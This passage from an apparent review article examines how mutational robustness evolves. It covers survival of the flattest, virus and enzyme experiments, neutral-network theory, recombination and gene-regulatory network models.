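If fitness is height on a map of genotypes, A sits on a tall, narrow peak and B on a lower, flatter one, which is why biologists call the effect survival of the flattest. The effect depends heavily on the mutation rate. With one mutation per thousand offspring, B's greater robustness would make up for being only 0.04% slower than A. If B were half as fast as A, it would need an average of more than 1.7 mutations per offspring to win. RNA viruses are the obvious candidates for this effect, because they do not correct copying errors and mutate far more often than organisms with DNA genomes.

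A flat type usually starts as a single mutant that replicates more slowly than its competitors. Wilke and Adami report that such a mutant can take over if and only if the strain it would grow into outcompetes the established one. Its chances depend mainly on how well its mutated descendants do, and its own replication speed has little effect.

In *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) argue that survival of the flattest is not an exception to natural selection, despite its name. On their account, the fittest type has the highest product of speed and robustness, and the mutation rate determines how much robustness counts. In their own model, the flatter type, strain B, does not win at every high mutation rate. Strain A's best genotype grows at 10 and its mutants at 6. The corresponding rates for B are 8 and 5, but its best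 genotype is more robust. A wins at low error rates, and B wins when the error rate per site is between 2.8% and 4.1%. Above that, A wins again because its mutants, which the model treats as immune to further damage, outgrow everything in B.

### Digital organisms and viroids

Wilke and co-workers tested the effect in 2001 with digital organisms, programs that mutate as they copy themselves and compete for processor time. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors for 1,000 generations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the low mutation rate copied itself at least one and a half times as fast as the one that came to dominate at the high rate, and in two of these pairs more than ten times as fast. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed directly, the faster one always won at low mutation rates and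 the slower one at high rates.

The paired design makes this strong evidence, at least for computer programs. Each pair shared an ancestor and evolved under conditions that differed only in the mutation rate, so the higher rate must have caused the difference in robustness. Wilke and Adami report that robustness increases even when genome length is fixed, so the programs did not simply grow longer and keep spare code. The increase apparently comes from encoding the same information in a more fault-tolerant way and giving up some highly optimised functions.

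*Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, by Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, repeated the competitions and confirmed the reversal, but the mutation rate at which it happened depended on how the programs' provisional starting fitness values were assigned. The original experiment had reused one set of these values in all the competitions between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new random values each time, the average turning point rose from 1.39 to 2.05 mutations per genome, although for one pair it fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair gave no clear pattern. They list mutation rates of about 0.8 to 1.1 for three RNA viruses that burst their host cells, which is below most of the digital turning points. They advise against applying the figures to natural viruses.

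The first biological test used viroids, RNA molecules that infect plants and do not code for any protein. In 2006 Codoñer and co-workers infected plants with two viroid species at once. One reproduced quickly, but many of its possible mutations would change how its RNA folds. The other reproduced more slowly but was more robust, because fewer of its mutations would change the fold. Ogbunugafor, Pease and Turner (2010), in *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases*, report that the fast species did better in ordinary plants and the robust species did better when the researchers exposed the plants to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations. This fits the theory, but two separate species differ in many ways and ultraviolet light does more than cause mutations, so the result alone cannot establish that robustness decided the outcome.

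### A virus that shares its host cell

In *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus*, Montville, Froissart and colleagues (2005) asked whether a virus would be less robust if it needed robustness less. They worked with φ6, an RNA virus that infects bacteria. When several φ6 particles infect one cell, a particle with a faulty gene can use the proteins that the others make. Frequent co-infection therefore protects the virus from the effects of its mutations, so selection for robustness in its own genome should be weaker.

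The team had six virus populations that descended from a single virus and had evolved for 300 generations. Three had regularly infected bacteria at a ratio of 0.002 viruses per cell, where only about 0.1% of infected cells contain more than one virus. The other three had done so at a ratio of 5, where about 97% of infected cells do. The researchers took ten viruses from each population and started a separate line from each virus. They then passed all 60 lines through 20 single-virus bottlenecks so that harmful mutations could accumulate, on average about one per line.

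As predicted, the viruses from the high co-infection populations were less robust. Their fitness changed more and varied more between lines. The team ruled out two other explanations, since the less robust viruses did not mutate more often and the two groups had been equally fit before the bottlenecks. Starting fitness matters because in φ6 a further mutation does less harm to an already weak virus. However, the effect was clear only for the groups as a whole. Individually, only four lines from the high co-infection group and three from the other lost a statistically significant amount of fitness.

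It is unknown whether the low co-infection viruses became more robust than their ancestor or the high co-infection viruses became less robust. Lenski and colleagues describe the result as a decay of existing robustness. If they are right, the experiment supports the idea that selection maintains robustness but does not show that selection produced it. Co-infection also lets viruses exchange genes and favours defective particles that exploit the others, so the two treatments differed in more than protection from mutations.

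### Vesicular stomatitis virus with and without a mutagen

In 2003 Wilke and Adami found no clear evidence that a slower virus had ever beaten a faster one through robustness. The study biologists cited most often involved vesicular stomatitis virus, an RNA virus of mammals and insects. One strain took over a culture when it made up a tenth of the initial population but not when it made up a thousandth. This difference could have been due to chance or to an advantage that depended on how common the strain was.

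A later experiment on the same virus gave much better evidence. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) requires a proof to show that the winner depends on the mutation rate and to measure the effects of mutations in each competitor. The team compared population A, which came from a genome assembled artificially from several virus isolates, with population B, which came from a natural isolate with a long history in laboratory cell cultures. The two differed at 54 positions in the genome. The team let one virus from each evolve for about 100 generations in the same hamster cells. Fitness rose by 54% in A and by a statistically insignificant 7% in B, and another 50 generations brought no further change in either.

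The researchers measured the clearings that 1,000 viruses from each population made in a layer of cells, since faster viruses make larger clearings. Population A contained the fittest viruses but also many very unfit ones. Fitness in B was much more uniform, with about a ninth of the variance on a logarithmic scale. B had about twice as many mutations per site as A in the two stretches of genome that the team sequenced, so its uniformity probably didn't come from mutating less. Its viruses had more similar fitness despite their greater genetic variety, as one would expect if B was more robust.

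The team then mixed A and B in equal numbers. A won in ordinary conditions. With the mutagen 5-fluorouracil, A's advantage shrank as the dose rose, and B won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. Higher doses of a second mutagen, 5-azacytidine, also helped B relative to A. A won in simulations based only on the measured fitness of individual viruses, so the speed of the starting viruses does not explain B's success.

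To test the second requirement, the team put 24 lines from each population through repeated single-virus bottlenecks for about 25 generations. The lines from A lost much more fitness than those from B. An average harmful mutation reduced fitness by an estimated 44.3% in A and 6.1% in B.

Other differences between the populations could have produced the reversal, and Sanjuán and colleagues checked the most likely ones. B might have been better at keeping the mutagen out of its genome. After three rounds of growth at a high dose, the frequency of mutations had risen about fivefold in A and threefold in B, so some difference of this kind is possible. But B still carried more mutations than A. To reduce the chance that a rare beneficial mutation would decide the competitions, the team started each with only about 100 viruses of each type. They also repeated the experiment with four pairs of single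 clones, and on average B's clones again did better as the dose increased.

The two populations differed in the harm that each mutation did, but not significantly in the rate of harmful mutations, which was 0.062 per generation in A and 0.112 in B. Under the 1966 formula, the harm per mutation should not affect the average fitness of a clonal population, so A should have won at every dose. Sanjuán and colleagues conclude that the formula fails at high mutation rates, where many genomes carry several mutations and some mutations reverse earlier ones. Another, simpler reason may be that the formula applies only once mutation and selection have reached a balance, which takes time after a sudden dose of mutagen. Until then, a population whose mutations are mild loses fitness more slowly, so B could have won a short competition but might not have won a long one.

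### Has selection built robustness in nature?

The competition experiments show that selection can favour a robust virus over a fragile one, but not how the robust virus became robust. Population B was already robust when Sanjuán and colleagues added the mutagen. It had become robust at an ordinary mutation rate, at which A outcompeted it in the same experiment. Its robustness could have come from selection for robustness earlier in its long laboratory history, from selection for something else, or from chance.

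Ogbunugafor and colleagues noted in 2010 that the literature generally lacked examples of direct selection for robustness in living systems, and tried to observe some. They exposed populations of the virus φ6 to ultraviolet light before each of 20 rounds of infection. All three populations that received 15 minutes of light per round were extinct by the tenth round. Of the three that received two and a half minutes, only one ended up surviving the light better than the ancestor, by about 17% on average at most of the other doses tested. Even this improvement is hard to interpret, because the virus may have survived through particles that resist damage rather than a genome that tolerates mutations. The experiment was also short, at only 20 generations.

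RNA viruses have the highest mutation rates of any organisms, but Sanjuán and colleagues report that they are generally very sensitive to mutation compared with more complex microorganisms. Their genomes are small, with little redundancy and no repair systems, and many of their genes have several functions. Their populations are also very large, so selection can remove mutants efficiently. Their sensitivity fits Krakauer and Plotkin's argument better than the simple rule that the advantage of a buffer grows with U, which would put RNA viruses among the most robust organisms. It also suggests that the conditions under which the flattest type wins, such as treatment with a mutagenic drug, are unusual even for RNA viruses.

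### The yeast transcriptome

In *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome*, Proulx, Nuzhdin and Promislow (2007) claimed to find the effects of direct selection in baker's yeast, which has a much lower mutation rate. They treated the amount of RNA the yeast makes from each of more than 5,000 genes as a separate trait. For each gene, they calculated three kinds of robustness, based on how little its RNA level varied between 35 stressful environments, between strains that each lacked some other gene, and between 30 wild strains from Californian vineyards.

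Their test relies on s cancelling out of the advantage of a buffer. If selection acted directly on both kinds of robustness, environmental robustness should be related to a gene's importance for fitness. Genetic robustness should instead be related to the number of mutations the gene could buffer. The team assumed that this number is higher for genes whose proteins interact with many others and are therefore central in the cell's protein network. If genetic robustness were only a by-product of environmental robustness, as in the congruent hypothesis, it should have no separate relationship with network position.

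Some results matched the idea of direct selection. The two measures of genetic robustness were correlated with three measures of network position, with coefficients of 0.07 to 0.11, compared with 0.003 to 0.04 for environmental robustness. The genetic measures also remained correlated with each other after Proulx and colleagues controlled for environmental robustness. They concluded that congruence alone could not explain the pattern and that direct selection had played a part.

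These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation between genes and is statistically significant only because there are so many genes. The strongest correlation between kinds of robustness, 0.26, was between environmental robustness and robustness to gene knockouts, a link that the congruent hypothesis predicts.

Other results contradicted the predictions. Genes that yeast cannot live without had higher genetic robustness, although a gene's importance was predicted to affect only environmental robustness. Genes whose protein sequences had been under the strongest selection were predicted to have the highest environmental robustness but had the lowest. Proulx and colleagues suggest that yeast benefits from adjusting the activity of these genes to its surroundings, which would make the variation useful plasticity. This explanation is reasonable, and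 they found some support for it in growth data, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

The theory is about a gene's ability to buffer mutations in other genes, but the team measured how steady a gene's own RNA level remains when other genes change. A steady supply of a central protein might help the cell cope with mutations elsewhere, but the team did not test this.

More importantly, the test compares direct selection with congruence and leaves out the intrinsic hypothesis. Central genes may have steadier RNA levels because of how the cell regulates them, without any selection for robustness. Another weakness is that selection has already acted on the genetic differences among the vineyard strains. If changes in the activity of central genes are especially harmful, selection will have removed more of the variants that cause them, and central genes will look robust even if new mutations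 change their activity as much as that of other genes. The study therefore gives some evidence against congruence as the only explanation, but much less for the direct selection claimed in its title.

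## Can a population become robust by drifting among equally fit genotypes?

The virus experiments did not show how a population becomes robust. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, described a process that requires no buffering gene and, unlike survival of the flattest, no slowing of reproduction. In their model, a population spreads by mutation over a neutral network. If the population is large enough, it ends up concentrated on genotypes with many neutral neighbours, although these genotypes reproduce no faster than the rest.

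### Equal fitness and unequal losses

Every genotype on the network has the same fitness, and every genotype off it has much lower fitness. The population has a constant size, M. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and each offspring has a probability μ of carrying a single mutation. Each of the K possible mutations is equally likely. For example, K = 54 for an RNA molecule of 18 bases, because each base can change into three others.

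A genotype's neutrality, d, is the number of its K neighbours that lie on the network. An offspring of this genotype stays on the network with probability

1 − μ(1 − d/K).

Two genotypes with different values of d therefore produce equally many offspring but lose different shares of them.

Now take a population so large that chance plays no part, and wait until the share of each genotype stops changing. Let Pₛ be the share of the population on the network that has genotype s, and let ⟨d⟩ be the average neutrality of these individuals. In each generation, mutation shrinks their number by the factor 1 − μ(1 − ⟨d⟩/K), and reproduction then makes up the loss. Because the shares are constant, mutation must shrink the number of individuals with genotype s by the same factor. Those that remain are unmutated offspring of s and mutant offspring of its neighbours on the network. (The model ignores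 the few mutants that arrive from outside.) So

(1 − μ(1 − ⟨d⟩/K)) Pₛ = (1 − μ) Pₛ + (μ/K) × (sum of the shares of the neighbours of s).

Subtracting (1 − μ)Pₛ from both sides and dividing by μ/K leaves

⟨d⟩ Pₛ = sum of the shares of the neighbours of s.

There is one such equation for every genotype. Matrix notation combines them into

⟨d⟩P = G·P,

where P is the list of all the shares and G is the network's adjacency matrix, a square table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. P is thus an eigenvector of G, meaning a list that G merely multiplies by a constant, and the constant ⟨d⟩ is the corresponding eigenvalue. A matrix can have many eigenvectors. But by a theorem of Perron and Frobenius, the matrix of a connected network has only one (up to scale) whose entries are all positive, and it belongs to the largest eigenvalue. Shares of a population cannot be negative,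 so the population's average neutrality is the largest eigenvalue of G.

How robust a large population becomes depends only on the shape of the network, not on the mutation rate or the fitness values.

### A star with five genotypes

Suppose a network consists of one central genotype and four leaves. The centre has all four leaves as neutral neighbours, while each leaf has only the centre. A population spread evenly over the five genotypes would have an average neutrality of (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6.

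An even spread does not last. Suppose each genotype has ten possible mutations, a tenth of offspring mutate, and each genotype starts with 1,000 individuals. Of the 100 mutants from the centre, 40 land on leaves and 60 leave the network. Of the 400 mutants from the leaves, 40 land on the centre and 360 leave the network. The centre now has 940 individuals and each leaf has 910. Neutral mutations moved 40 individuals in each direction, so the centre has more only because 6% of its offspring left the network, compared with 9% for the leaves.

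The centre's share keeps growing until it holds a third of the population and each leaf holds a sixth. The average neutrality is then 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2.0, which is the largest eigenvalue of the star's matrix. The equation holds for every genotype. A leaf's only neighbour, the centre, has a share of 1/3, which is twice the leaf's 1/6. The centre's four neighbours have a combined share of 4/6, which is twice the centre's 1/3. The leaves never disappear, because the centre keeps producing them as mutants and they reproduce as fast as it does.

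The mutation rate determines how long the change takes, but not where the population ends up. If a tenth of offspring mutate, the centre's share gets halfway from a fifth to a third in about 17 generations. If only one in a million mutated, this would take nearly two million generations.

### Why small populations gain nothing

The calculation assumed a population spread over many genotypes at once. If M times μ is far below 1, new mutations are so rare that each one either disappears or takes over before the next arrives. Nearly all individuals then share one genotype, and the population moves over the network as a single walker.

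A mutant appears in such a population with probability Mμ per generation. If it is outside the network, selection removes it. If it is neutral, drift spreads it through the whole population with probability 1/M. The population therefore moves to any particular neighbour at the rate Mμ × 1/K × 1/M = μ/K. This rate is the same in both directions along every link, so over a long time the population spends equal time on every genotype in the network.

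On the star, the walker alternates between the centre and a leaf. It has four ways to leave the centre and one way to leave a leaf, so it stays on a leaf four times as long. It spends a fifth of its time on the centre, and its average neutrality is 1.6, the plain average over the network. A fragile genotype loses more mutants than a robust one, but no robust competitors are present to benefit.

Wright's objection to Fisher's modifiers also applies here, because the centre's advantage over a leaf cannot exceed μ, which is too small to outweigh drift in such a population. But μ in this model is the mutation rate of everything that affects the phenotype, so it can be far higher than the rate for a single gene.

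### A simulation with RNA

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules of 18 bases. A computer program predicted how each sequence folds. Sequences that folded into a chosen target shape copied themselves about once per unit of time, and all others about once per 10,000 units. The network consisted of 51,028 sequences with the target shape. Each had between 1 and 24 neutral neighbours out of 54, with an average of 12.0. The largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix was about 15.7.

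Populations of 10,000 molecules converged on an average neutrality of 15.7, as predicted, which is 31% above the network average. Those that started from a fragile sequence with 5 neutral neighbours became more robust, while those that started from one of the most robust sequences, with 24, became less robust.

The team also varied the population size from 20 to 10,000 and the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.5 per copy. Average neutrality depended only on the product of the two, Mμ. It stayed near 12.0 when Mμ was below 1, then rose with Mμ until it levelled off at 15.7 when Mμ was about 500. A population can therefore exceed the threshold and still get only part of the possible gain. The simulation assumed the theory's simple fitness values and single mutations, so it is a good check on the mathematics, particularly for finite populations, but not on whether real molecules evolve this way.

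### An experiment with an enzyme

In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) ran the first laboratory test. They evolved the gene for a cytochrome P450, an enzyme that adds oxygen to other molecules, in bacteria. In each generation, they copied the gene with an error-prone method that introduced an average of 1.4 mutations. A mutant counted as functional if it had at least 75% of the parent's total activity. Activity above this threshold gave no advantage, so all functional mutants were equally fit.

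In the large population, the researchers tested 435 mutants per generation for 15 generations, and every functional one contributed equally to the next. They also kept 22 separate lines of one sequence each for 25 generations, testing a single mutant per line in each generation. If the mutant worked, it replaced the old sequence; otherwise the old sequence stayed. Keeping the old sequence after a failure is essential to imitate a small population. If the researchers had tested mutants until one worked, the lines would have quickly left fragile sequences instead of getting stuck there. On the star, a walker that moves to a neutral neighbour at every step spends half its time on the centre and has an average neutrality of 2.5, which is higher than even a large population's.

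At the end, 50% of new mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the single-sequence lines. The enzymes from the large population were also more resistant to heat and to urea, a chemical that unfolds proteins. This suggests that stability beyond what an enzyme needs to fold lets it tolerate mutations that make it less stable, even though the extra stability does not improve its function.

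But the parent gene had already scored 48%. The large population gained only two percentage points, or nine more working mutants out of 435, well within sampling error. Most of the gap came from the single-sequence lines, which fell to 43% by generation 5 and 40% by generation 10. As with the φ6 virus, the experiment is better evidence that selection maintains robustness than that selection builds it.

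The parent's history may explain its high initial robustness. The researchers had obtained it by evolving a population of 174 sequences for 16 generations, with about four mutations per gene, which should itself have favoured robust sequences. Bloom and colleagues estimated from their measurements that 35% of mutations are neutral for an average sequence on the P450 network and 51% for an average sequence in a large population at equilibrium. By these estimates, the parent was already close to the large-population value, and the single-sequence lines drifted down towards the network average. A more convincing test would start a large population from an unusually fragile parent, which should visibly gain robustness because the theory predicts the same end point from any start.

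The experiment also had only one large population. A statistical test shows that its mutants worked more often than those of the single-sequence lines, but not how much a second large population would have differed. Bloom and colleagues argue that a population of this size should evolve almost predictably, and its share of working mutants did stay between 45% and 52% throughout.

They estimate that in nature the product of population size and mutation rate per protein is about 10 to 100 in bacteria, probably much higher in many viruses, and probably too small in humans and other multicellular organisms for drift to increase robustness much. If proteins behave like the simulated RNA, bacteria would get part of the possible gain in robustness and humans almost none.

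### Which networks allow it

A large population gains no robustness if every genotype on the network has the same neutrality, because no position is better than another. The review *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* describes a limit in which random networks come so close to this case that no significant robustness evolves.

For other networks, van Nimwegen and colleagues said only that a population's average robustness is typically above the network average. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, proved that it always is if neutrality varies across the network, genotypes off the network leave no offspring, and mutation is symmetric, meaning that each mutation is as likely as its reverse. If mutation is instead biased towards genotypes with few neutral neighbours, a large population can end up less robust than the network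 average.

Real mutation is often asymmetric. In the P450 experiment, 64% of the mutations in the unselected control lines changed A to G or T to C, and only 4.5% did the reverse. The large population still stayed more robust than the single-sequence lines, so symmetry is evidently not necessary for this effect, although the proof does not cover asymmetric mutation.

Altenberg also corrected the common summary that populations move to the genotypes with the most neutral neighbours. In one example, a gene can occur in 1 to 64 copies, each mutation adds or removes one copy, and one of the two extreme numbers is lethal. Of the 63 viable genotypes, 62 have only neutral neighbours, so neutrality doesn't distinguish them. Yet in a large population their frequencies differ twentyfold and rise with distance from the lethal genotype. A genotype several steps from the lethal one has descendants that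 are also safe from lethal mutations, and the eigenvector reflects all of these later generations.

Drift among equally fit genotypes can make a population robust only if robustness is heritable. Under house-of-cards mutation, a mutant's genotype is random and unrelated to its parent's. All parents then have equally poor mutants, and Altenberg showed that a population can gain practically no robustness.

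Some conclusions of the original model also depend on its assumption that fitness has only two levels. If there are several levels above zero and each offspring has at most one mutation, a population's robustness rises with the mutation rate instead of staying constant. Robustness here is measured relative to the lowest value possible at that mutation rate.

A population also needs time to become robust by drifting. Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012), in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones*, compare a neutral network to an island covered in trees, where seeds that fall into the sea are lost. The forest's long-term growth depends on how much of it stands near the shore. But a forest that starts from one seed on a long, thin island loses many seeds before it has spread. In one of their simulated networks, a population that started on a badly placed genotype ended up about a ten-thousandth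 as large as one that started on the best genotype. When the environment changes often, these early losses can matter more than the robustness the population would eventually reach.

Altenberg doubts whether results for infinite populations apply to whole genomes, because possible genomes vastly outnumber individuals. Szöllősi and Derényi (2008), in *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness*, offer a partial answer. A population stays in a small region of the network for a long time, and its robustness adjusts to the shape of that region long before the population has explored the rest. Simulations by Klug and Krug (2022), in *Conflicting effects of recombination on the evolvability and robustness*, support this. They followed 100 individuals among 1,024 possible genotypes, half of them lethal. The population was too small to occupy all the viable genotypes,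 but it became more robust than the network average once it contained several genotypes at a time.

### Recombination makes the effect stronger

So far we have assumed that offspring inherit their whole genome from one parent. Recombination usually makes a large population much more robust. Klug, Park and Krug (2019), in *Recombination and mutational robustness in neutral fitness landscapes*, show why with a two-gene model. Each gene has a normal allele, 0, and a mutant allele, 1. The genotypes 00, 01 and 10 are equally fit, and 11 is lethal. Both possible mutations of 00 are neutral, but 01 and 10 each have only one neutral mutation.

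If the population were spread evenly over the three viable genotypes, 67% of mutations would be neutral. In a large population without recombination, the figure is about 71% when mutations are rare. With frequent recombination, it approaches 100%. When 01 and 10 recombine, their offspring can be 00, which survives, or 11, which dies and so removes two mutant alleles from the population. A 00 parent never produces 11 by recombination. The mutant alleles therefore become rare, and almost the whole population ends up as 00.

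In the two-gene model, the share of mutations that are neutral depends on the ratio of the recombination rate r to the mutation rate per gene, μ. When r is much larger than μ, this share is roughly 1 − √(μ/r), or 90% if recombination is a hundred times as frequent as mutation. Klug and colleagues note that recombination is more frequent than mutation even in most bacteria and archaea, which biologists long regarded as essentially clonal.

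The effect is larger with more genes. In a model with 1,000 genes, where a genotype is viable if it has at most 100 mutant alleles, about 20% of mutations are neutral when the population is spread evenly across viable genotypes. Selection without recombination raises this to 57%, and strong recombination raises it to almost 100%. Far more genotypes have exactly 100 mutant alleles than fewer, so mutation keeps pushing a clonal population towards this limit. When parents at the limit recombine, some offspring have more than 100 mutant alleles and die, while others have fewer and survive.

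Less orderly networks show the same trend. Szöllősi and Derényi generated random networks of 200 genotypes by two methods. Without recombination, genotypes in large populations had on average 1.7 to 1.8 times as many neutral neighbours as the network average. This ratio was 2.0 to 2.2 when recombination and mutation were equally frequent, and 3.0 to 4.0 when recombination was a hundred times as frequent as mutation.

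Recombination cannot help a population that has only one genotype at a time, so the threshold for population size remains. It can also fail to increase robustness on some networks. If the viable genotypes form a ring around a lethal centre, the genotypes that recombination produces most often need not be robust. Recombination may also confine a population to a small cluster of viable genotypes that is less robust than the rest of the network. In the simulations by Klug and Krug, strongly recombining populations stayed so close to robust genotypes that they took an extremely long time to reach the rest of the network, where a new environment might have favoured a different genotype.

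Chapel and de Boer (2026), in *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination*, studied a more detailed model, in which 20 regulatory proteins control one another and 200 target genes. An individual's fitness depends on how close the activity of its target genes is to a set of optimal values. They evolved populations of 1,000 for a million generations, with and without recombination, ten times under each set of conditions. They then introduced random mutations and measured how much gene activity changed. The populations with recombination consistently evolved greater robustness, at both mutation rates tested and from all three kinds of starting network.

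Complexity does not explain the extra robustness of the recombining populations. The researchers had suspected that it might, because a change in one protein should matter less if many proteins share control of each gene. But recombining and clonal populations reached the same level of complexity, and within populations complexity had almost no correlation with robustness. Populations that evolved without any selection also reached this level, so complexity in the model is a by-product of the large number of complex networks that work.

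The model goes beyond a strict neutral network because fitness declines gradually away from the best values. It is also artificial in ways that favour robustness. Individuals average one or 4.4 mutations per generation, so the product of population size and mutation rate is 1,000 or more, far above the threshold. Chapel and de Boer chose these high rates because the complexity of the networks did not settle within a feasible time at lower ones.

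### Selection or by-product?

Biologists describe this process in conflicting ways. Van Nimwegen and colleagues call it neutral evolution, because the competing genotypes all have the same fitness. Klug and colleagues cite the same result as an argument that robustness is adaptive. *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* also treats it as adaptation. In its model, large clonal populations found one region after another with better arrangements of neutral genotypes, and their average fitness rose in steps although no fitter genotype existed.

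Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of fitness. The centre of the star is no fitter than a leaf if fitness is the number of offspring, but it is fitter if fitness is the number of descendants a few generations later, because more of its offspring survive mutation. *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* explains the selective force with two groups of gene networks, one robust and one fragile, which mutations hit equally often. The only difference between the groups is that the fragile one loses more members.

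The extra robustness of a large population evolves because it reduces the harm from mutations, so it fits the adaptive hypothesis. Hermisson and Wagner's test leads to the same conclusion for the star, whose centre is more robust than neighbours with the same phenotype and fitness. Robustness can evolve this way without a gene for robustness, and it needs to benefit only an individual's descendants, not the individual itself.

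The network average is the mean robustness of all the genotypes that work. A population too small for selection to act on robustness also has this average, so it is intrinsic rather than selected for. Comparing it with the evolved value shows how much robustness selection adds.

| System | Neutral mutations, network average | Large population without recombination | Large population with strong recombination |
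|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated RNA, 18 bases | 22% | 29% | not tested |
| Cytochrome P450 (estimates) | 35% | 51% | not tested |
| Two-gene model | 67% | 71% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000-gene model | 20% | 57% | nearly 100% |

The network average makes up about three quarters of the evolved robustness in the RNA and about two thirds in the enzyme, the two systems based on real molecules. In the 1,000-gene model it makes up only about a third, or a fifth with strong recombination. The share produced by selection therefore depends on the shape of the network and on how the organism reproduces, and it cannot be worked out from a single figure for robustness.

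This also helps to explain why RNA viruses are so sensitive to mutation, even though their large populations and high mutation rates should give them the full benefit of this process. The theory compares a population only with the average robustness of its own network. A virus with a small genome and multifunctional genes may have a network with a very low average, so it could be far above that average and still be more fragile than yeast.

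## How much robustness is there before any selection for it?

To measure the intrinsic part of a system's robustness, researchers need the average robustness of all genotypes that do the same job. A computer can list every working sequence for an RNA molecule of 18 bases. Gene networks and proteins have far too many possible genotypes for that, so researchers draw random samples and compare them with evolved systems. The comparison is fair only if the random systems do the same job as the evolved ones.

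### Networks that have to settle down

Many genes code for proteins that switch other genes on or off. Wagner (1997), in *Does Evolutionary Plasticity Evolve?*, studied a simple model of such networks, in which each gene is either on (+1) or off (−1). The genotype is a table of numbers. The entry wᵢⱼ is the effect of gene j's product on gene i, positive if it activates the gene and negative if it represses it. At each step, the model adds up the effects on every gene and switches the gene on if the total is positive and off if it is negative:

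Sᵢ(t + 1) = sign of (wᵢ₁S₁(t) + wᵢ₂S₂(t) + … + wᵢₙSₙ(t)).

Development consists of repeating this step from a fixed starting state. If the network reaches a state that no longer changes, that state is the phenotype.

A two-gene example shows how the effects of mutations can differ. Suppose both genes start switched on. Gene 1 receives 0.6 from its own product and 0.3 from gene 2, for a total of 0.9. Gene 2 receives 0.5 from gene 1 and −0.2 from its own product, for a total of 0.3. Both totals are positive, so both genes stay on. A mutation that changes the 0.5 to 0.8 makes no difference. Changing the 0.5 to −0.4 instead switches gene 2 off permanently, producing a new phenotype. If a mutation changes the 0.6 to −0.8, both genes keep switching on and off indefinitely, and development fails.

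Wagner selected for networks that reached a particular state. After a long period of this stabilising selection, a much smaller share of mutations changed the pattern of gene activity.

Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, asked whether robustness could evolve without selection for a particular state. They simulated populations of 500 ten-gene networks for 400 generations. Each offspring inherited each row of its table from one parent or the other, and about one in ten had a mutation. In some runs any stable state was acceptable, so only networks that never settled died. The phenotypes in these runs drifted far from the original, but the networks still became more robust. In networks with three quarters of the possible links between genes, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73% to 95%.

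Siegal and Bergman concluded that canalisation may be an inevitable consequence of complex development. They compared it with dominance, which Kacser and Burns had similarly explained as a consequence of how enzymes work in series. A plausible mechanism is that a mutation has fewer chances to divert a network that settles in fewer steps. In the simulations, the number of steps fell as robustness rose.

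However, only the 73% is clearly intrinsic, because it describes random networks that had only to reach a stable state. The rise to 95% came over later generations, as fragile networks lost more of their offspring than robust ones. Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett (2006) make this objection in *Wagner's Canalization Model*. They simulated populations of 10,000 networks with four, seven or ten genes, with and without recombination, and with and without a required final state. Robustness increased in every version. For two genes, they also calculated the outcome with neutral-network mathematics. The calculation matched the simulation, with few networks remaining near the edges of the working region. They describe the effect as selection for producing more viable offspring. On that reading, the gain is adaptive even without selection for a particular phenotype.

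Siegal and Bergman had tried to exclude this kind of selection. In one run, each pair of parents kept producing offspring until one offspring developed stably, so fragile parents left as many descendants as robust ones. Robustness still increased, but this procedure removes competition only between families. Within a family, offspring whose rows work well in many combinations are still more likely to survive, so those rows probably still spread.

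Some of the model's other results depend on its details. Siegal and Bergman found that densely connected networks gained the most robustness, but the number of links had little influence in the simulations in *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*. Canalisation in those simulations was greatest when genes responded symmetrically to activation and repression, which is a common assumption in such models but not a very realistic one. Wagner's rule also assumes this symmetry, since a gene that is off still influences the others. When Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett gave inactive genes no influence, the share of harmless mutations was already high at the start, then rose and levelled off. So robustness evolves under either rule, but the amount present before selection depends on how the modeller represents a gene.

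### Stripes in a fly embryo

The wiring in these models is random, but in 2000 George von Dassow and co-workers simulated a real network that maintains stripes of gene activity in the fruit fly embryo. The stripes mark the boundaries and direction of the future body segments. In each repeating unit of four rows of cells, one row expresses the gene *wingless*, the next expresses *engrailed*, and the other two express neither.

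Ingolia (2004), in *Topology and Robustness in the Drosophila Segment Polarity Network*, explains why this model became well known. The model has about 50 parameters, such as reaction rates, and almost none of them had been measured. The team therefore tried thousands of random combinations, and about 0.5% produced the correct, stable pattern.

That is a remarkably large share for so many parameters. If each of the 50 independently had a 90% chance of taking a suitable value, about 0.5% of combinations (0.9⁵⁰) would work. If the chance were 10%, only one in 10⁵⁰ would. The team had not tuned the network to be robust. It had added two interactions to its first version, but only to make the model form the right pattern.

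Ingolia traced the robustness to these two interactions. Each completes a positive feedback loop, in which a gene's activity promotes more of itself. Such a loop can make a cell bistable, meaning the gene stays on if it starts on and off if it starts off. Ingolia worked out which parameter values should make both loops bistable and tested 25,000 random combinations. About 8% met the conditions, and 6.8% of those formed the pattern, compared with about 0.05% of the rest. *A Calculus of Purpose*, an essay on Ingolia's work, compares the effect to digital electronics, which resist noise better than analogue circuits because a signal has to change a lot before a 0 becomes a 1.

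This is a good example of the intrinsic hypothesis. Stripes persist only if cells stay in their current state, and a state that cells stay in is hard to disturb. A network that can maintain stripes is therefore already somewhat robust. The original model could not reproduce what happens to the stripes when cells divide. Ingolia's revised model could, and it also worked with many random combinations of parameters.

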